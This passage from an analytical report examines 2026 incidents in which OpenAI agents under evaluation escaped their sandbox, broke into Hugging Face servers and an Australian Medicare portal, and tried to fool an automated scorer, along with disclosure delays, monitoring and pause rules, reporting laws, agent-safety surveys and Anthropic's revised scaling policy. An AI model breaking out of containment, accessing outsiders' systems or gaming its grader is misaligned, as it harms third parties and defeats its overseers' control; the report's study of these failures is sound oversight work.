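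The break-in happened on 18 June 2026, or early on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the first access. OpenAI had known about the break-in for at least 29 of those days. It attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

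OpenAI told Hugging Face about its suspicions within about a day of the alert, long before it understood the attack. It could also have sent Services Australia a provisional warning while it investigated.

The government was slow as well. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for public tips, which staff checked once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber-security officials. The agency's systems had never detected the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion in late September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long. He said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded that the company's protocols were not good enough.

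On 16 September, between the email and the announcement, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, together with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. The framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", which lets OpenAI delay publishing the details for security reasons. Delaying publication is sensible because a public report could show others how to get into a system that hasn't been repaired, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the system's owner, who has to repair it.

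### Who found out first

The table compares OpenAI's two chat post-mortems with its two most prominent agent incidents.

| Incident | Harm began | OpenAI noticed | OpenAI told those affected | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data leak | 20 March 2023 | The same day | Within 4 days | OpenAI, within 4 days |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 25 April 2025 | Within 3 days | Through public posts | Users, within days |
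| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | After 8 days | After 9 days | Hugging Face, after 5 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August, up to 55 days | After 84 days | Australian government, after about 14 weeks |

OpenAI was not the first to tell the public about either agent incident. Four cases from one company are too few to show a trend, and they are not typical, because a table like this can't include incidents that nobody noticed. But we would expect this order of disclosure, since ChatGPT's users could read the flattery in its answers, while nobody was watching the agent in the Medicare portal.

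Other developers have this problem too. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The UK's AISI also took three days to notice that its own test agents had attacked outsiders in July.

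### Safeguards that began at release

These cases suggest that OpenAI had tied many of its safety practices to product releases, while its agents were already causing harm during training and evaluation. Its classifiers, product instructions and auto-review protected customers but did not cover the Hugging Face evaluation. Its monitoring of agents' written reasoning covered many important training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but it did not cover this evaluation either.

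This arrangement made sense for chat assistants, but an agent can harm outsiders as soon as it can reach them, even if it isn't for sale. OpenAI relied on the sandbox to keep the Hugging Face agents from reaching outsiders. When the sandbox failed, few of the other safeguards were in place.

By contrast, OpenAI applied the practices of a product launch to its own staff's use of its long-running model. It published its account of that episode in the same week that it disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The two cases involved different models and tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the release practices could work inside the company when someone applied them.

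Wider coverage would not have been enough. On 27 June the monitoring covered the right activity and a person looked at the alert, but OpenAI had no rule to stop by default and no way to get what one team knew to the people deciding whether to continue. So running ChatGPT for three and a half years, and writing good post-mortems about it, did not by itself teach the company how to respond to misbehaving agents.

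### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI first stopped the evaluation and cut the research systems' internet access. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. Withdrawing an internal model evidently takes longer than rolling back a ChatGPT update, partly because the company may have to search for running copies.

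OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and moved staff to security and alignment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August. OpenAI restarted that run two days later, according to *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra the following week.

OpenAI intends the new rules to outlast the pauses. It now requires staff to monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that uses tools in training or evaluation. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm.

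This rule would have changed what happened in June if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The responders knew the activity was real but judged that it could continue. The new rule would have required them to pause it, because the breach was not a false alarm. The rule's effect therefore depends on which alerts count as most severe, and staff who regard odd behaviour in a hacking test as normal might again rate it too low.

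OpenAI also plans to train agents to stop when a task is broken. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Some were probably impossible. Better tests would remove part of the temptation, but customers will also give agents impossible tasks by mistake, so the training is worth having.

By December 2026 the general pauses were over. OpenAI had again halted much of the work on its most capable models in September. It resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A second halt so soon after the reforms probably means both that the reforms were inadequate and that the company had become more willing to stop.

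Some evidence suggests that the reforms themselves have survived. In August, OpenAI promised a central way to stop models' tasks, and its Control Room system provides one. METR is due to examine the monitoring of OpenAI's largest training run. To judge whether the 30-minute rule works, METR would need to see how often responders missed the deadline and which alerts they decided were not severe.

### Legal duties to report

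The law did little to speed up either disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It can apply to models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

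But the law defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Medicare break-in falls far short of this. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face agents might meet that description, but a lawyer could argue either way because they mostly tried to fool an automated scorer rather than their developer.

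New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027, too late for any of these cases.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, gives them five days to report a serious cyber-security breach and up to 15 for some other kinds of harm. But the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale when it took part in the Hugging Face attack, while the model that did most of the damage was a prototype OpenAI never meant to release. The reporting rules may therefore cover GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack but not the prototype's.

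All these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so they could not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident. The reports also go to regulators, so a company could meet every California deadline without telling an Australian agency that an agent had accessed its files.

Australia is considering whether anyone committed an offence, and its government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Criminal law is hard to apply to these cases. Hutchins points out that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack anybody. A duty to warn the owner of any system that an agent enters without permission would avoid this problem because it would apply regardless of the developer's intent.

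## Surveys of developers: how widely the practices are kept

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which train their own models and employ large safety teams. Most companies that sell agents build them on somebody else's model. If those companies don't keep up the safety practices, the practices protect only some of the people who use agents.

### Thirty agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 agents by the end of 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept those that could work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on their own and change things on a computer. The agents also had to be on public sale or freely available, usable without programming, general in purpose, and either popular or from a prominent developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion.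 This left 12 chat products with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms where businesses set up their own agents.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and a colleague checked every entry. They read documentation and papers and tried demos, but did not test how the agents behaved. Eight of the fields concern safety, which makes 240 entries for 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. The share of entries without public information was highest for the business platforms (66%) and lowest for the chat products (44%).

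| What the developer made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bug bounty or a way to report vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A safety framework | 15 |
| A sandbox or similar containment | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The more common practices are mostly ones that software companies had before language models. Compliance with security standards is even more common, and only five agents had no documented compliance with a standard such as SOC 2, which covers how a company protects its customers' data. Business customers often ask for such certificates, but probably few ask whether anyone has checked that the agent stays within its task.

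The survey has no separate count of developers that let people report harm by an agent. The closest category is vulnerability reporting. Even the 18 developers that accept vulnerability reports may have no suitable place for a complaint from a patient whose file an agent opened without permission, because the patient has not found a vulnerability.

The smallest counts depend on definitions. Staufer and colleagues list four agents with their own system cards in one passage and two in another. Claude Code is one of the four, but its entry cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Opus 4.5, the model it runs on. It is debatable whether this counts as a system card for the agent.

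### What a company gets with the model

Nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company that builds on Claude automatically gets the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model, as well as Anthropic's abuse monitoring, because its requests pass through Anthropic. But it has to stage its own rollout, red-team its own tools and decide when its agent should ask the user for confirmation. In this respect, trained behaviours spread more easily than deployment practices.

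Safeguards carried over from chatbots may be weaker in agents. Models that refuse a request in chat sometimes carry it out with tools, and how often an attack succeeds can depend on the software around the model. The finished agent therefore needs its own testing, which most developers do not report having done. The AI Agent Index website counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Developers disclose a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of them, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes the complaint that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model.

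Once Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, starts a task, the user cannot easily intervene until it finishes. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet and no third-party testing, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. In 2025, outside researchers found several ways to redirect Comet.

Business platforms share responsibility for safety with their customers. HubSpot's Breeze lets customers build agents from templates. By default, these agents ask for approval before acting, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run without it. HubSpot cannot foresee everything customers will do with a model they are unable to inspect. Seven of the 13 business platforms offer optional guardrails but document no sandbox, so a customer who leaves the guardrails off may have little protection.

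Agents also need to tell strangers that they are AIs, which chat assistants mostly didn't have to do. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent does this by default. Six agents identify themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT agent cryptographically signs its requests so that websites can verify where they came from. Something similar could have helped Hugging Face identify its attackers in July 2026, though a signature helps only if the agent still uses it after leaving its sandbox.

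### Whether disclosure improved in a year

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first survey of this kind and covered 67 agents at the end of 2024. Three of its counts have rough equivalents in the second survey.

| Disclosed | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 of 67 (19%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Internal safety tests | 5 of 67 (7%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
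| External safety tests | 6 of 67 (9%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |

The share of agents with internal tests more than doubled, but the number was five in both surveys. The share rose because the second survey covered fewer agents, chosen partly for the size of their developers. The first included 18 academic projects, which rarely have a safety policy. Removing those 18, and assuming that none of them disclosed anything, raises the shares for 2024 to 27%, 10% and 12%. The increase in policies is still large after this adjustment, but the other two differences are only a few agents in either direction.

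Even the increase in policies may be due to which agents the surveys covered. Staufer and colleagues also left only nine of the original fields unchanged, and describe their survey as a revision rather than a repeat. The two surveys are good evidence that published safety tests were rare in both years, but they are poor evidence of a trend.

Both also measure only what developers disclose. Five of 30 developers published test results, so at least five agents had been tested, but the true number could be much higher. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries. About a quarter replied, and four offered substantive comments. A company with unpublished tests could easily have mentioned them then, so the lack of replies is some evidence that many had little to add, though busy companies may have just ignored the email.

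Disclosure can also make a careful company look worse than one that never checks its customers for misuse. Claude Code is the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but it is also one of eight agents with a known incident or security concern. Its incident is the 2025 espionage campaign, which the public knows about because Anthropic detected and reported it.

Surveys can also make the opposite error of giving credit for practices that do little. PacketLabs, a security firm, tested HubSpot's agents for weaknesses, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results, so customers know only that a test took place. Casper and colleagues worried that developers would game the survey with selective or token disclosures, which is partly why they chose not to turn it into a scorecard.

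### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies from A+ to F. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, sent each company a questionnaire and gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. They used fixed standards rather than grading on a curve, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the domains.

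| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | no |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | no |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | no |
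| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | no |

The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit and is itself one of the ten indicators of information sharing. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company can oppose that policy and still monitor its agents well. These two indicators can't explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but Z.ai and Alibaba are only a hundredth of a point apart, so their order isn't meaningful.

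The grades concern companies and their models much more than particular agents, but the reviewers noticed a weakness that later mattered for agents. OpenAI had disclosed that some outside testing finished only after broad use inside the company, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. The index was public by 7 July 2026, four days before OpenAI's agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers.

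Yet the institute also named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, because of its broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. The attack on Hugging Face took place during one of OpenAI's evaluations. A company scores well on the six indicators in that domain by testing for dangerous abilities, drawing out a model's full ability in those tests, and inviting outsiders to check. None of the indicators covers whether the test is safely contained, so a company can earn a good mark for an evaluation that harms someone.

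### How long written commitments last

Half of the 30 agents surveyed came with a safety framework, but that count stays the same when a company rewrites its framework. For example, Claude Code's entry lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic removed the policy's best-known promise eight weeks after the survey's cut-off date.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023, when language models were essentially chat interfaces, according to Anthropic (2026). It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying at the time that it would have to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes this as a commitment to pause. Version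 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment.

Anthropic gives three reasons:

1. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing does not show that they are dangerous, and longer laboratory studies finish after stronger models are already out.
2. Governments have moved slowly, and American politics has turned towards competitiveness and growth.
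3. Some safeguards for the highest levels may be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND says that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

The first reason is weaker than it looks. Anthropic says that when it was unsure about a threshold, it added the safeguards. The uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments, but it did not stop Anthropic from following its own rule. The third reason is more important and more awkward, because a promise to pause without adequate safeguards matters only when a company can't put those safeguards in place. Anthropic could reply that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. That may be true, but Anthropic could have foreseen it just as easily in 2023.

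In place of the promise, Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, though no model required such a review when the new version came out. Anthropic has since let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of its directors, request these reviews and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). It also added a sentence saying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, a freedom any company already had.

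Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic is basically giving up on hard commitments and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. He still thinks breaking a commitment openly is better than breaking it silently later. An Anthropic insider, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), answers that the policy always let the company revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic could not back out of its commitments. A critic replying on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that this was the case.

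Both can be right, since the text allowed revision while employees described it as binding. Outsiders trying to predict what a company will do should therefore read the clause on amendments first. Anthropic also resolved one lapse by relaxing the rule. In 2024 it admitted finishing a set of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It said this would avoid rushed work, which is plausible, but the longer interval was also easier to meet.

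Not every revision loosened the policy. Anthropic also promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These reports address agentic misalignment.

These surveys document OpenAI's changes less well. Unlike Anthropic, which removed a promise, OpenAI kept its requirements but may relax them. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, its updated Preparedness Framework leaves room to adjust requirements in response to what competitors do, and its leaders can overrule the internal Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also retreated from commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

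The written commitments did not predict companies' behaviour very well. OpenAI halted training more than once in the months after the reviewers criticised its framework, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training that summer, though no promise obliged it to. But both acted after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The abandoned pledge would have applied before any such harm, when a company faces less public pressure to stop and needs a rule more.
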